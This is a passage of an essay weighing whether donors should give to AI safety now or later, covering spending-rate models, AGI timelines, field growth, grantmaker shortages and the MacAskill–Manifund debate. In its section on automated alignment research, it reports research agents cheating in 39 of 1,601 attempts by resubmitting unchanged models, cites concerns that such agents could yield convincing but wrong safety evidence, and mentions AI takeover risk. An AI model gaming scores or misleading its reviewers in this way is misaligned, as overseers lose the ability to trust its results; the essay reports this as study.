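A harder safety problem raises the best spending rate when AGI is near and lowers it when AGI is far away. The likely reason is the S-shaped curve. A funder facing a hard problem starts on the flat part, where a little more work hardly matters. If AGI is decades away, it makes sense to let the money grow until there is enough to reach the steep part, but eight years is too short for that, so the funder has to spend right away.

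Much of the 35 percent spending rate comes from assumptions other than the median AGI date. With a 50 percent chance of AGI within eight years, the simple formula gives a rate of about 7 to 12 percent, using Cook and Corlouer's η of 0.7, their δ and their returns. The S-shaped curve, the rising price of influence and the exact probabilities of different AGI dates must account for the rest. A donor who doubts those parts of the model should also doubt the highest rates.

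Getting the rate exactly right matters less than the spread in the table suggests. In the medium case with AGI due in 2030, the best schedule scores 39 percent higher than spending 4 percent a year forever. But a funder who spent each year's growth and kept the capital constant would do nearly as well, because the best schedule generally beats that rule by only 5 to 15 percent.

Saving was seldom the best plan when AGI was expected soon. Cook and Corlouer found one exception with a 2030 median, where the chance of success started at 0.1 percent, the discount rate was only 0.5 percent, and research could largely replace influence. Even with AGI expected around 2050, the funder should spend fast if influence is essential and about to become expensive.

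A warning raised U by 36 percent when the funder could spend a tenth of the money over six months, and by 56 percent when the funder could spend a fifth over a year. It also raised the best spending rate before the warning, which surprised Cook and Corlouer. These gains are less reliable than the other results because the model uses different exponents before and during the warning, which makes the comparison depend on the unit of money. For research, the exponent falls from 0.3 to 0.05. The first exponent gives 3.8 times as much research as the second if we count $200 million in millions, and 119 times as much if we count it in single dollars.

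Cook later ran the model with random draws for nearly all the inputs instead of one best guess for each. The best fixed rate was 4 to 6 percent a year. If the rate could change once, the best rates were about 8 percent until 2030 and 6 percent afterwards. He used few samples and allowed for a warning, which he expected to lower these rates. They still summarize the model's implications under uncertainty better than the 35 percent, which holds only if AGI is near and the problem is hard.

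In Cook and Corlouer's second model, the funder has a single stock of things that grow, such as money, skills, people and trust, and can use it up to produce work that helps immediately but soon loses its value. The best plan used up 5 to 10 percent of the stock a year if AGI was expected around 2030, and up to about 3 percent if it was expected later. These rates look much lower than the first model's, but "saving" here includes training people and building organisations, which cost donors money now. Funding a fellowship, for example, may count as spending in the first model but as saving in the second.

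### How well the 2022 inputs hold up

The model has around 40 free inputs. Cook, who chose the values, wrote that he spent at least five minutes thinking about each one, and sometimes no more. The funding inputs are the most out of date. Cook and Corlouer started from $32.3 billion in effective altruism as a whole and assumed that about 15 percent of all funding, or at least $4 billion, was for AI safety. But $17 billion of the total was the fortune of Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, which collapsed within weeks.

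Losing Bankman-Fried's money lowers the estimated growth rate as well as the starting sum. Cook and Corlouer estimated growth of about 20 percent a year by comparing the $32.3 billion with $10 billion in 2015. Without his money, the same calculation gives about 7 percent. In their model, both less money and slower growth lower the best spending rate. In the simple formula at η = 0.7, slower growth raises it, because a lower return makes waiting less attractive. The S-shaped curve probably explains the difference, since a funder who expects to be rich can aim for the steep part straight away.

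Unlike the corrections for money, the change in AGI forecasts favours faster spending. In October 2022 the Metaculus median was 2040, so the middle column of the table was the natural one to use. Now even Cook and Corlouer's shortest case, which gave the funder eight years, allows about twice as long as the Metaculus median. I expect the earlier date to outweigh the corrections for money, but only a new run of the model could settle this.

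The model assumes that funding always grows in proportion to the money already there, so it leaves out the possibility of a new donor suddenly arriving with billions. Cook and Corlouer tried adding a predictable flow of new funders and doubted that it would change much. That test doesn't cover a large windfall at an uncertain date, which AI safety may now get from the shares of AI companies.

In the model, the funder also can't change when AGI arrives, so a donation that helps pass a law slowing AI development adds to influence but doesn't delay AGI. Cook and Corlouer thought donors could do little to change the date if AGI is coming soon. If donors can delay it, early spending is worth more than the model implies.

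Cook and Corlouer thought the biggest weakness of their model, especially for people who expect AGI late, was that it leaves out research that universities, governments and companies would do anyway. They reasoned that the omission hardly matters if others do little, and that the funder's own schedule hardly matters if others do a great deal. Most donors probably expect something in between, in which case the omission could change the best spending rate.

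### What a wrong date costs

AGI forecasts moved by years during 2026, so it helps to know how much a funder loses by planning for the wrong one. *How important are accurate AI timelines for the optimal spending schedule* (Cook, 2022) uses the same model to study this question. It finds the best spending schedule for a short forecast, with a median of 2027, and for a medium one, with a median of 2039, then scores both schedules under both forecasts.

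| | Short forecast is right | Medium forecast is right |
|---|---|---|
| Schedule for the short forecast | 0.213 | 0.127 |
| Schedule for the medium forecast | 0.178 | 0.172 |

The scores are values of U, the discounted chance that AGI goes well. A funder who is sure of the medium forecast and then switches to the short one gains 20 percent by changing schedule, while a funder who switches from short to medium gains 35 percent. Being wrongly confident that AGI is near is therefore the worse mistake, because the money is gone by the time it is needed. The gap is wider in the second model, where the gains are 18 and 45 percent.

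Revising the spending schedule gained almost nothing when a funder's credence in the short forecast changed by less than 10 percentage points, and very little even when it rose from 40 to 60 percent. A donor who already gives weight to both the AI Futures Project and Metaculus therefore has little reason to revise the schedule after each new forecast.

These scores use the same guessed inputs as the first study, and Cook was less confident in them. They also describe a funder who spends from a fixed fund. An individual who gives away their savings in 2026 and is wrong about AGI will usually still have a salary in 2030, so giving too early hurts them less than it hurts the funder in the table. In 2022, Cook thought the field as a whole was spending too little even for the medium forecast, so he favoured more spending whichever forecast was right.

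### Whether to bet on short or long timelines

A donor who thinks AGI could arrive on a wide range of dates might still plan only for the early ones, on the grounds that money does more good if AGI comes soon. People often argue this because few others are preparing for an early AGI and the danger is greater. Forethought's *Are Short AI Timelines Really Higher-Leverage?*, a research note from January 2026, disputes this claim. "Leverage" here means how much good an effort does if a given timeline turns out to be true, regardless of how likely that timeline is.

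Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, compares worlds where AI research becomes fully automated by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. For a donor who wants to prevent AI from taking control from humanity, a donation does good equal to the reduction in that risk multiplied by how valuable the future would be without a takeover. Most arguments about timelines cover only the reduction in risk.

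Two Forethought researchers separately estimated the second factor, on a scale where 1 is the best achievable future, and both put it highest if AGI arrives in 2035. One gave 0.21 for 2027, 0.27 for 2035 and 0.14 for 2045. The other gave 0.044, 0.068 and 0.043. If AI progress is very fast, a handful of people are more likely to seize most of the power. If it is slow, authoritarian governments, above all China's, are likely to control more of the future. By these estimates, an effort has to reduce the risk 29 to 54 percent more if AGI arrives in 2027 than if it arrives in 2035 to do the same good.

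Forethought thinks that experienced researchers and policy workers who can start today probably clear that bar and should focus on the shorter dates, but that funders probably don't. If AGI comes soon, the field will be short of skilled people, and it will be hard to spend tens of billions of dollars well before the deadline. With more time, organisations can grow, and donors may be able to fund AI systems that do research under human control, which could use far more money. So Forethought advises funders to plan for dates closer to 2035. For people who want to improve the future in ways other than preventing a takeover, it tentatively suggests 2045, because humanity is more likely to survive in those worlds and benefit from the improvements.

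Forethought calls the note rough and says that the same people might rank the dates differently on another day. The gap of 29 to 54 percent is small compared with the disagreement about how likely each date is. If a donor thinks the 2027 world is twice as likely as the 2035 world, work aimed at 2027 needs to reduce the risk only 65 to 77 percent as much as work aimed at 2035 to be the better choice. The limit on spending tens of billions most directly concerns large funders, and it affects a small donor only if others bring in that much money.

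Ord's *Broad Timelines* also warns against planning around a single date. It points out that even Kokotajlo, whom many people regard as a spokesman for short timelines, gave an 80 percent range from 2027 to after 2050 in an earlier forecast. Ord gives the example of writing a book, which keeps 80 percent of its expected value if there is a one in five chance that it comes out too late.

The most detailed reply came from a commenter under the essay, who put the chance of fully automated AI research at 25 percent within two and a half years and 50 percent within five. The commenter thinks most people should focus on short timelines because fewer people are working on them, an early AGI would arrive in a world more like today's and so is easier to plan for, and the risk is higher, which leaves more of it to reduce. The commenter also expects work aimed at an early AGI to remain useful if AGI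 comes late, whereas work aimed at a late AGI tends to be less useful if it comes early.

That last point is the strongest for a donor deciding when to give. A researcher who trains in 2027 can still do useful work in 2035, but money saved for 2035 does nothing for AI safety if AGI arrives in 2028 and donations can no longer help. However, the commenter was arguing mainly about labour, and a project funded in a hurry may have little lasting effect.

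Donors who plan for AGI in 2035 may still have reason to give early, because some work needs funding years before it has its main effect. Forethought's examples include reaching out to students, supporting candidates for junior political offices and helping to build an AI safety community in China. These would achieve much less if AGI came in 2027, but research may keep more of its value. Vladimir Nesov (2025) argues in *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research* that even a very incomplete research programme can be useful when AI systems take over research, because people can direct the AI to continue it. Without one, they would have to rely more on the AI's own judgment about what to study.

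## Whether money for AI safety buys more now or later

In Cook and Corlouer's model, money becomes research as soon as the funder spends it, but real projects need time to find and train people. Groups that try to change policy often spend years getting to know officials first. These delays favour early money. Later money has advantages too, because donors learn over time which work matters, and AI systems are starting to do some research far more cheaply than people can. These factors all affect v, the relative value of a later dollar, as does the wealth that AI company shares may bring into the field.

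### How fast the field grows

*AI safety field growth analysis 2025* estimates that about 1,100 people worked full time on AI safety in 2025, 600 of them in technical research and 500 in policy and other work. The same writer estimated 300 and 100 for 2022, which implies annual growth of 26 percent in technical research and 71 percent in the rest. These rates are probably too high, because the 2025 list covers more organisations. The trend lines in the 2025 analysis give 21 and about 30 percent, which are probably too low, because the method assumes that every organisation has always had its present staff. Many of the staff numbers are guesses from team pages and LinkedIn.

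MATS, a fellowship that pairs newcomers with experienced researchers, gets far more applications than it can accept. *AI safety undervalues founders*, by someone who helped MATS grow, reports that fellow applications rise 1.8-fold a year and mentor applications 2.2-fold, while the number of researchers who end up working in the field rises only 1.25-fold. According to MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?*, 2,203 people applied for summer 2026, 126 received offers, and another 63 whom mentors had ranked went on a waiting list. MATS now offers each fellow a $19,200 stipend and $24,000 of computing, so places for those 63 would have cost about $2.7 million before housing, food and staff. Funding them would have been worthwhile only if the mentors had time for more fellows.

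People who publish at all after AI safety training seem to do so within about a year. In a MATS survey from the third quarter of 2025, 36 percent of respondents from that summer's cohort had published something since the programme, compared with 73 percent from the previous cohort and 74 percent from the one before that. The analysis covers only 106 people, and because they chose to respond, the true shares are probably lower.

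Suppose a gift trains one researcher, who starts doing useful work a year later and continues until AGI arrives on a known date. If every year of work is equally valuable, delaying the gift loses a larger share of the researcher's total work the sooner AGI arrives.

| AGI arrives in | Years of work if the donor gives now | Years of work if the donor waits a year | Return needed for waiting to win |
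|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 1 | 0 | none is enough |
| 4 years | 3 | 2 | 50% |
| 6 years | 5 | 4 | 25% |
| 10 years | 9 | 8 | 13% |

If AGI is only a year away, a gift to train new researchers achieves nothing even if the donor makes it today. A donor who believes the shortest forecasts should therefore fund people who already work in the field and don't need to be trained first.

Training can also compound, because the people it brings in go on to recruit others. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* cites MATS as an early grant that succeeded. *MATS Autumn 2026 Fellowship* counts 527 alumni, who have founded more than 30 initiatives. MATS says 75 percent of those who finished before 2026 now work in the field, which would be roughly 400 people, more than a third of the field's 2025 count. But MATS and the source of that count define the field differently, and nobody knows how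 many alumni would have joined it without the program.

People who urge early giving sometimes compare this compounding to an investment return. If the researchers a gift trains recruit others as quickly as the rest of the field does, the gift's effect grows as fast as the field, perhaps 20 to 40 percent a year. That is better than a stock index but worse than the 60 percent a year that some holders of AI shares hope for. Much of the field's growth happens without its donors. In an automated classification of titles and abstracts, safety work made up 0.3 percent of the papers accepted at three leading machine learning conferences in 2019 and 8.3 percent in 2026. Over the same period, the share of safety papers with a known link to a dedicated safety organisation or funder fell from 5 of 9 to 150 of 954.

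### Laws and the first donors

Laws and public institutions often start small. The US Congress passed a weak civil rights act in 1957 and much stronger ones in 1964 and 1965, and Social Security was also modest at first. Advocates of early giving hope that the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation will grow in the same way. They also argue that an accident could make new laws possible at any time, and that officials will then turn to people they already know. They expect donors to have less influence once many voters care about AI, because politicians will follow the voters.

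These examples are all successes, and plenty of weak first laws stay weak. Seven years also passed between the first civil rights act and the second, while the Metaculus median leaves only about four. The argument supports funding policy work now instead of later, but it also means some policy work may already be too late.

New organisations need time before they can use large sums. In *Philanthropy Needs Ambitious Projects Immediately*, Bentham's Bulldog (2026) dropped earlier advice to save and give later, because new money may soon fill many of the best opportunities. Nick Laing replied in a comment that it is usually best to start small, and that new lobbying groups can rarely spend millions well in their first couple of years. Another commenter, Marcus Abramovitch, said that founders need some money to start. If both are right, a modest gift to a new group in 2026 also helps it use a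 large one in 2028.

Early donors also influence which views spread. AI policy organisations disagree about the main dangers, how openly to talk about extinction, and how closely to work with AI companies. The ones that get money first can hire, build a reputation and advise later donors. This gives early donors unusual influence, but it also means a bad early choice does more harm.

### Being wiser in a year

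Donors who wait may choose better. A commenter made this point on LessWrong, an online forum where people discuss AI safety, in reply to an article that urged AI company shareholders to sell and donate most of the proceeds at once. A year earlier, the commenter had put much of their wealth into a donor-advised fund. They had since decided that the best opportunities were organisations that such a fund can't give to, because it may only support charities with a particular US tax status, and those charities can do little lobbying. They thought this was a substantial reason to wait, but not enough to outweigh the reasons for giving soon.

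Another participant gave an example with invented numbers. A donor thinks $1 for their favourite project now does as much good as $1.70 for the same project in a year. But by then they may have found something better, so $1.40 that they can give to anything is worth as much as $1.70 that must go to that project. The donor should wait only if the money will return more than 40 percent over the year. If they could not switch projects, the threshold would be 70 percent.

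In this example, the freedom to switch adds 21 percent to the value of the money. That is reasonable if the donor has about a one in five chance of finding a project twice as good, or a one in ten chance of finding one three times as good. Founders Pledge's estimate of the gains from learning is close to this. Its ninefold gain over ten years is about 4.5-fold without investment growth, or roughly 16 percent a year.

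Most of the threshold comes from the $1.70. The Metaculus median implies a yearly chance of AGI of about 17 percent, which accounts for a factor of only 1.2. The remaining factor of 1.4 must come from considerations such as lead times and richer donors later. If a donor gives those no weight, learning and the chance of AGI cancel out, and almost any positive return favours waiting.

Several people replied that spending is how donors and researchers learn, because projects funded this year produce results that everyone can use next year. Someone else argued that the owner of the donor-advised fund, who had postponed the decision, might have discovered the political groups a year earlier by trying to choose a recipient. Others pointed out that people will be wiser still the year after next, so the argument for waiting to learn more would, on its own, justify waiting until it is too late. One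 participant advised donors to list the questions that could change their plans and to fund work that would answer them.

These replies are weaker for a small donor, who can learn from other people's spending, as Founders Pledge assumed. A small donor should still give now if nobody else would fund the project, or if the donor would study the options only when they had to make a decision.

The topics safety researchers study change over time. Among the safety papers at the three conferences, the largest topic until 2022 was resistance to inputs designed to fool a model. Interpretability, the study of how models work internally, overtook it in 2023, while research on deception and dangerous abilities grew from almost nothing. A donor in 2020 could have found almost no such work to fund.

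### What happened when FTX collapsed

The value of a dollar can also change within months. The FTX Future Fund, paid for by Sam Bankman-Fried and colleagues, opened in February 2022 to fund work on humanity's long-term future, including AI safety. By the end of June it had made about $132 million in grants and investments. FTX went bankrupt in November. The fund's staff resigned and warned that it probably could not pay many of the grants it had promised, and FTX's new managers later asked recipients to return money they had received. Coefficient Giving paused most new grants for work on the long-term future, then resumed them with a higher bar.

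One person who remembers the period thinks that FTX's Future Fund may have doubled the money available for AI safety. People left their jobs to start organisations, including some who had been earning money to donate it. When the fund disappeared, the field had about as much money as before the fund but many more applicants, so grants were much harder to get. The same person guesses that perhaps hundreds of people had made sacrifices to change careers and would not have done so without the fund's money, but nobody seems to have counted them.

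A donor who gave in the spring of 2022 was competing with the Future Fund, but the same gift a year later, after the fund collapsed, could have rescued a good project. Waiting would have paid off only by luck, because few people foresaw the collapse. The clearer lesson for people deciding now is that it is risky to leave a job because of donations that nobody has received yet, including any from AI company shares.

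### How high the bar is

According to accounts from 2025, grantmakers considered the bar for funding high and good projects were going without money. The largest funder, Coefficient Giving, has since expanded very quickly. Its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* reports commitments to technical AI safety, security and training of $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and a likely total above $1 billion in 2026. In August 2026 alone, Coefficient Giving committed $352 million, about as much as in all of 2025. It says it puts impact ahead of giving out money when the two conflict.

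Its technical AI safety grants grew from $40 million in 2024 to more than $140 million in 2025, while the team tripled in size. The team judged that the good done per dollar stayed about the same. With η = 1, the last dollar in 2025 would have done less than a third as much good as the last dollar in 2024, unless the supply of good projects also grew. It probably did, since the field was growing and a larger team could find more projects. However, the team was assessing its own grants.

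A shortage of grantmakers may matter more than any shortage of money or good projects. In *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, Luke Muehlhauser (2026) expects a new grantmaker at Coefficient Giving to move more than $30 million in their first year. Without that hire, the money usually sits unused for another year. Yet Muehlhauser had to extend the application deadline because too few people applied. A former grantmaker there says apparently good proposals were turned down or left waiting too long, mostly because nobody had time to assess them. *AI safety undervalues founders* adds that grantmakers have sometimes deliberately slowed the growth of young organisations.

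If a donor relies on professional grantmakers, their money may achieve more once there are more grantmakers. Donors who can judge projects themselves have an advantage now, which will shrink as the large funders hire more grantmakers. These donors can give small amounts. One person who makes small grants described paying £10,000 for six months of training, after which the recipient wrote what was then the third most upvoted piece of research on the Alignment Forum, a site for technical AI safety work.

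### AI systems that do the research

Money given later may also buy more because AI systems can do some of the research. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 ten faults of AI models to fix, including deception, telling users what they want to hear, and answering disguised harmful requests. Five copies worked in parallel on each fault for up to 48 hours. Each copy proposed a way to retrain a small model, trained it for about 30 minutes on one chip, tested it on three to five public tests, and then tried again. The agents could not use a stronger model as a teacher or train on test questions. Methods were also rejected if they made the model clearly worse at maths, general knowledge or following instructions.

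For all ten faults, the best method also improved the model's score on a test the agents had never seen. For comparison, Chen and colleagues asked 28 researchers, with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety, to spend up to eight hours each developing a method. On all seven faults the researchers worked on, the agents beat the best human idea after an average of 6.4 hours. But the researchers couldn't test and revise their ideas, and the agents' score was partly luck, because it was the best of about 150 attempts. Chen and colleagues do not treat the result as a direct comparison.

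An agent cost about $4 an hour in model fees, while the researchers were paid $150 an hour. The saving per project was proportionally smaller, because five agents running for 48 hours cost about $960, plus the chips, and eight hours of a researcher's time cost $1,200. However, the agents delivered a tested method, while the researcher delivered only an idea.

In a further test, a weaker model, Claude Sonnet 5, had 60 hours to improve an early version of Opus 4.8 that had not been through most of Anthropic's safety training. The improved model scored 65 percent on an automated audit, compared with 72 percent for the released version. Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* calls the results early positive signals, but acknowledges that the faults were narrow and that nobody tested whether the improvements survive extensive further training.

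The agents were caught cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, most often by resubmitting an unchanged model to get a higher score by chance. Claude also monitored the agents, so the figure depends on how well one Claude model catches another. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that the monitoring caught most of the cheating, but warns that this may not hold for future models.

Research that nobody can score automatically is harder to hand over to AI agents. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute argue that agents could produce convincing but wrong evidence that a model is safe, even without meaning to deceive anyone. Training rewards work that looks right to human reviewers, so the mistakes that remain are the ones reviewers tend to miss. Agents that share training may also make the same mistakes, in which case agreement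 among many studies would be weaker evidence than it seems. The case rests mostly on argument rather than measurement, but it concerns the questions a donor would most like answered, such as whether a powerful model is hiding its aims.

If AI can do a share s of a project's work at 1/c of the usual cost, a dollar buys 1/(1 − s + s/c) times as much. If half the work becomes ten times cheaper, a dollar buys about 1.8 times as much. Even if that half became free, a dollar would buy only twice as much, which would just offset a q of 0.5. Donors may not get the whole benefit, though, because AI companies can run such agents themselves and may leave less of this work for donors to fund.

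Agents also depend on earlier human work. The agents in the study needed tests to score themselves against, and Chen and colleagues say a main obstacle is that nobody has yet learned to measure some faults. They also ran the agents without the survey of published research that the agents normally started from. Those agents closed 21 percent of the gap to a perfect score on one fault, compared with 29 percent for agents that had the survey, though the researchers ran each version only once. A donor could reasonably pay people now to discover new faults and build tests for them, and wait to fund the search for fixes to known faults until AI can do it more cheaply.

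## Keeping money in reserve for the period of fastest AI progress

A donor who expects AI systems to do more and more of the research could save most of their money until AI can do nearly all of it, and then give during an intelligence explosion. The spending formula rules this out because it assumes that any money left when AGI arrives is wasted. MacAskill, who in 2020 doubted that it was an unusually good time to give, rejects that assumption. He thinks donors should spend most philanthropic money during the intelligence explosion, with the main spending starting when AGI arrives.

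### MacAskill's case for waiting

MacAskill made this case on 30 July 2026 in a podcast with Tom Davidson, a Forethought colleague who studies how fast AI progress might become. Forethought's *Should Philanthropists Save Their Money for the Intelligence Explosion?* summarises the conversation, which was informal and covered early-stage research.

Part of the argument for keeping money in reserve is that it could grow quickly. If transformative AI is coming and the stock market hasn't priced it in, an investor who expects it could plausibly multiply their money by 10 to 100. With tenfold growth, which is 78 percent a year over four years, the break-even rule favors waiting whenever q × v × k is above 0.1. A donor who is sure to follow through and sees an even chance that money will still matter would then do more good by waiting, even if a later dollar does only a quarter as much good as one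 today. Whether the market underprices AI is a separate dispute. Returns this high would probably also come with a lower q.

Another reason to wait is that organisations struggle to grow today because they can't hire good people quickly. MacAskill and Davidson expect this bottleneck to disappear once AI can replace human workers, since a donor could then expand a project by paying for more AI labour. If AI costs a thousandth as much as people, a dollar buys about 20 times as much when AI does 95 percent of the work, and 1,000 times as much when it does everything. Most of the gain therefore comes with the last few tasks, and nobody knows when AI will take those over.

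They also expect relative prices to shift when mental work becomes cheap, leaving "crazy philanthropic bargains" for anyone who adapts faster than large institutions. They argue that the patent system would then stop making sense, because it is hard to justify rewarding an invention with a temporary monopoly if AI makes inventing cheap. Donors could direct AI systems to research biodefence, information security or interpretability. They could also fund neglected subjects that need little besides thinking, such as population ethics and social choice theory, the study of how to combine many people's preferences into one decision.

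MacAskill seriously worries that his own argument fails if donors can learn to give well on a large scale only by trying things in the real world, one after another, because no amount of AI labour would speed that up. For example, a group that drafts a law can't find out whether officials will enforce it until legislators have passed it.

He and Davidson also discuss whether overspending attracts grifters. *The funding conversation we left unfinished*, an essay about the period when FTX's money was arriving, gives some reason to think so. It repeats a report from that time of online groups devoted to gaming the admission process for grants, when one fellowship was offering an unconditional $50,000. Releasing a reserve all at once would offer applicants far more money and leave less time to check them.

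MacAskill thinks the case for waiting is much weaker for small donors, probably because a large funder runs out of good projects sooner. He estimates that the opportunities a large funder should take now come to perhaps hundreds of millions of dollars a year, so someone with $20 billion can't use most of it well today, though someone with $50,000 can.

### Manifund's reply

Manifund, a charity that runs an online platform for funding projects, replied a week later. *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion* (Carol N, 2026) reports that a draft by MacAskill suggested a large donor might give 5 percent of their current philanthropic budget before the end of 2029. Manifund thinks the figure should be 30 to 50 percent.

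Five percent spread evenly over the period is about 1.5 percent a year, close to the rate MacAskill favoured in 2022. Manifund's figures come to between 9 and 15 percent a year. The simple spending formula gives a result closer to Manifund's. With the Metaculus median, η = 1 and an 8 percent return, a donor who follows the formula gives away about 52 percent of the original sum by the end of 2029. But this result depends on assuming that money is worthless after AGI, which MacAskill denies.

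Manifund's main argument is that the people most likely to fund this work in future already hold AI shares, so their wealth will grow along with that of a donor who waits. Its example is a donor who could give $1 billion this year and supply half of the work's philanthropic funding. If the donor waits until the $1 billion has grown to $10 billion, the $100 billion a year that other holders of AI shares may give will have grown to $1 trillion, and the donor would supply only 1 percent of the total.

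The example assumes that a donor's impact is proportional to their share of total funding, which is roughly what η = 1 means. The table shows how the answer changes with η and total giving. Each number is how much good a dollar does if the donor waits while it grows tenfold, relative to giving it now. Total giving starts at $2 billion a year, as in Manifund's example, and the numbers leave out q and k.

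| η | Later total: $20 billion a year | Later total: $200 billion a year | Later total: $1 trillion a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 5.0 | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| 0.5 | 3.2 | 1.0 | 0.45 |
| 0.7 | 2.0 | 0.40 | 0.13 |
| 1 | 1.0 | 0.10 | 0.02 |

The $20 billion column is for a world where no new donors arrive and everyone's money grows tenfold. At η = 1, the donor gains nothing by waiting in that world, because everyone else earned the same return, and waiting is much worse than giving now if new donors add money. Even in the trillion-dollar case, waiting is better if η is below about 0.37. AI that fully replaces human labour might bring η down that far, because projects could grow without running short of people. So the disagreement is largely about how quickly returns will diminish once AI does the work, and nobody has evidence about that yet.

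A trillion dollars a year is an extreme figure, and that money would be spread over many causes. Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?* compares the coming money with US foreign aid cuts of roughly $40 billion a year. But it also predicts historically large increases in giving to AI safety, and the table shows that a hundredfold increase is enough to make waiting a mistake when η is above 0.5.

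In a comment on the article, a reader doubted that anyone could count on such returns, arguing that if they were easy to get, people in MacAskill's position should be starting a rival to the trading firm Jane Street. Manifund replied that obvious AI investments such as Nvidia had beaten the market by a wide margin in recent years. The reader owned as much of this kind of asset as possible but still would not treat its future return as known.

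Manifund also objects to leaving the spending to AI. MacAskill had suggested that a donor might hand the running of a foundation to "some aligned AI" (AI that reliably pursues the aims people intend). Manifund thinks that giving AI hundreds of billions of dollars to solve alignment sounds like letting it take over, and that donors should spend while people still have some power. This objection is strong for donors to AI safety in particular, because many of them are trying to bring about aligned AI, and money held back until it exists can't help produce it. The objection is weaker for causes outside AI safety and for research that people can check, such as the fixes that Anthropic's agents found for known faults.

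MacAskill's earlier work gives Manifund some support. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) expect AI to drive a century of technological progress in a few years, with many hard-to-reverse decisions coming in quick succession. They argue that people can't always leave these challenges to future AI systems, and they suggest actions to take now.

The two sides agree most about giving that prepares for later giving. MacAskill distinguishes three uses of money: ordinary donations, investing to donate more in the coming years, and spending now so that the donor can give more, faster and better at the crucial time. He thinks the third will often look best. Manifund agrees, but sees little difference between it and ordinary donations, which also give young organisations time to develop and teach donors what works. It doubts that moving quickly from small donations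 to huge ones works very well, and names MacKenzie Scott as the classic example of a donor who has done this.

In *Donating 80% While It Still Counts*, Kaufman describes how his family, who had given away half since 2014, drew on savings to give 81 percent in 2025. One of his reasons was that people who have made money from AI will probably give more soon, and donations now can help organisations prepare to use that money well.

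Both of Manifund's points about preparation depend on calendar time, as does MacAskill's main doubt. If learning takes years however capable AI becomes, a donor who has given away only 5 percent of their money by the end of 2029 will enter the intelligence explosion with few prepared recipients and little experience. Donors can judge a donation by whether it leaves people, tools or relationships that the field can still use in 2029, as training a researcher usually does and paying for a single conference often doesn't.

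Manifund's examples of what large donors could fund now are less persuasive. One is the 2026 US elections, on which it expects campaigns to spend $20 billion. Manifund argues that wise leaders would be very valuable during an intelligence explosion. But an extra $300 million would raise campaign spending by only 1.5 percent, and US charities can't support candidates. Manifund also suggests giving $100 million to its own regranting programme, which lets chosen individuals decide on grants.

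### Survival or the best possible future

Zvi thinks saved money will do very little. In a passage quoted by a commenter on Carol N's article, he argues that by the time the money has multiplied, AI will have killed us, we will have lost in some other way, or we will be winning. If we are winning, funding will be plentiful and the best chances to influence events will have passed. He accepts some hedging across possible futures and does not object to people saving for themselves, but he calls investing in AI to give more later "a really bad bet", partly because the investment may speed up the problem. The commenter adds that MacAskill hardly mentions risk in the podcast.

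Zvi doesn't consider a transition that lasts several years with the outcome still undecided, which is when a reserve would be useful. His argument is therefore strongest if the intelligence explosion takes months. According to an abstract on Forethought's *Our research* page, Davidson expects a shortage of training data to slow an intelligence explosion but not prevent it, which would give donors more time.

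Carol N traces part of the disagreement between Zvi and MacAskill to their different goals. Zvi mainly wants to prevent catastrophe. MacAskill believes that if humanity survives, some possible futures are enormously better than others, so aiming for the best ones is worth more than reducing the risk of extinction. Suppose the chance of survival is 80 percent and the average future after survival is 20 percent as good as the best one. Raising the chance of survival by one percentage point then adds 0.2 points of expected value, while raising the average quality by one point adds 0.8. Someone who accepts these numbers is less worried about dying before the money arrives, and may find it clearer how to improve the future after the intelligence explosion has begun.

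Waiting could still be a mistake on MacAskill's values, because the future could take a bad course early in the period. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar warned in 2025 that a small group, or even one person, could use advanced AI to seize power, including in established democracies. Money saved to improve the future would arrive too late to prevent a coup in the first few months.

The commenter who quoted Zvi also named some work with long lead times, such as growing plants in simulated nuclear winter conditions and building pilot factories. The commenter thinks the risk of nuclear war and pandemics rises sharply close to AGI, so this work has to be done well before then. Money reserved for crunch time would come too late to fund it.

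### Whether money keeps its use after AGI

Keeping a reserve also makes sense only if money will still be useful later. Economists who study full automation have given one reason to think it will be. In an episode of Forethought's *ForeCast* (2026), Trammell, who developed the standard model of patient philanthropy, discusses how full automation would make capital and labour "gross substitutes", which means that the owners of capital receive a larger share of all income as capital accumulates.

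Suppose owners of capital receive 40 percent of income and workers receive 60 percent, and capital then grows tenfold while the number of workers stays the same. If machines can do everything workers do, the owners' share rises to 87 percent. If machines and workers need each other, the owners' share falls, to about 6 percent when the elasticity of substitution (a measure of how easily one replaces the other) is 0.5. Savings could therefore support a donor or a charity after full automation, when wages no longer do.

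The same process makes a small saver less important relative to others. Trammell also argues that wealth is already becoming more concentrated because more of the returns go to private companies, whose shares most people can't buy. Having a smaller share of wealth matters a lot to a donor competing with AI billionaires for a politician's attention or for advertising space, because the supply of these grows slowly or not at all. It hardly matters to a donor who wants to buy research from AI systems, since that research could be cheap and plentiful.

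Economists are unsure what else will stay scarce. In *What remains scarce after AGI* (2026), a discussion with Trammell, Alex Imas uses the example of the economist David Ricardo to show how hard such predictions are. Ricardo missed that when automation made some goods cheap, people would spend the savings on services, which created new work. Imas suggests that economists instead start from an imagined outcome, such as workers receiving no share of income, and ask what could have led to it.

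A donor can use the same method by imagining that it is 2032 and the money they saved for AI safety turned out to be useless. AI may have taken control, other donors may have given so much that the money wasn't needed, or the companies that owned the best AI may have refused to sell access to outsiders. In all of these cases, giving in 2026 would have been better. Saving is better in a narrower set of futures, where the transition is slow, outsiders can buy good AI labour, and important projects still lack money.

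A donor who holds money in reserve also needs the legal system to keep working. On another ForeCast episode, Sam Hammond, an economist at the Foundation for American Innovation, a US think tank, discusses a "distributed denial of service" problem for courts and regulators, a term borrowed from attacks that overload a website with requests. AI could produce claims and applications faster than officials can process them. A donor whose money sits in a fund, under a contract or in a foreign account relies on these institutions to release it, and they may be slowest when the donor most urgently needs the money.

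### What a reserve would need to work

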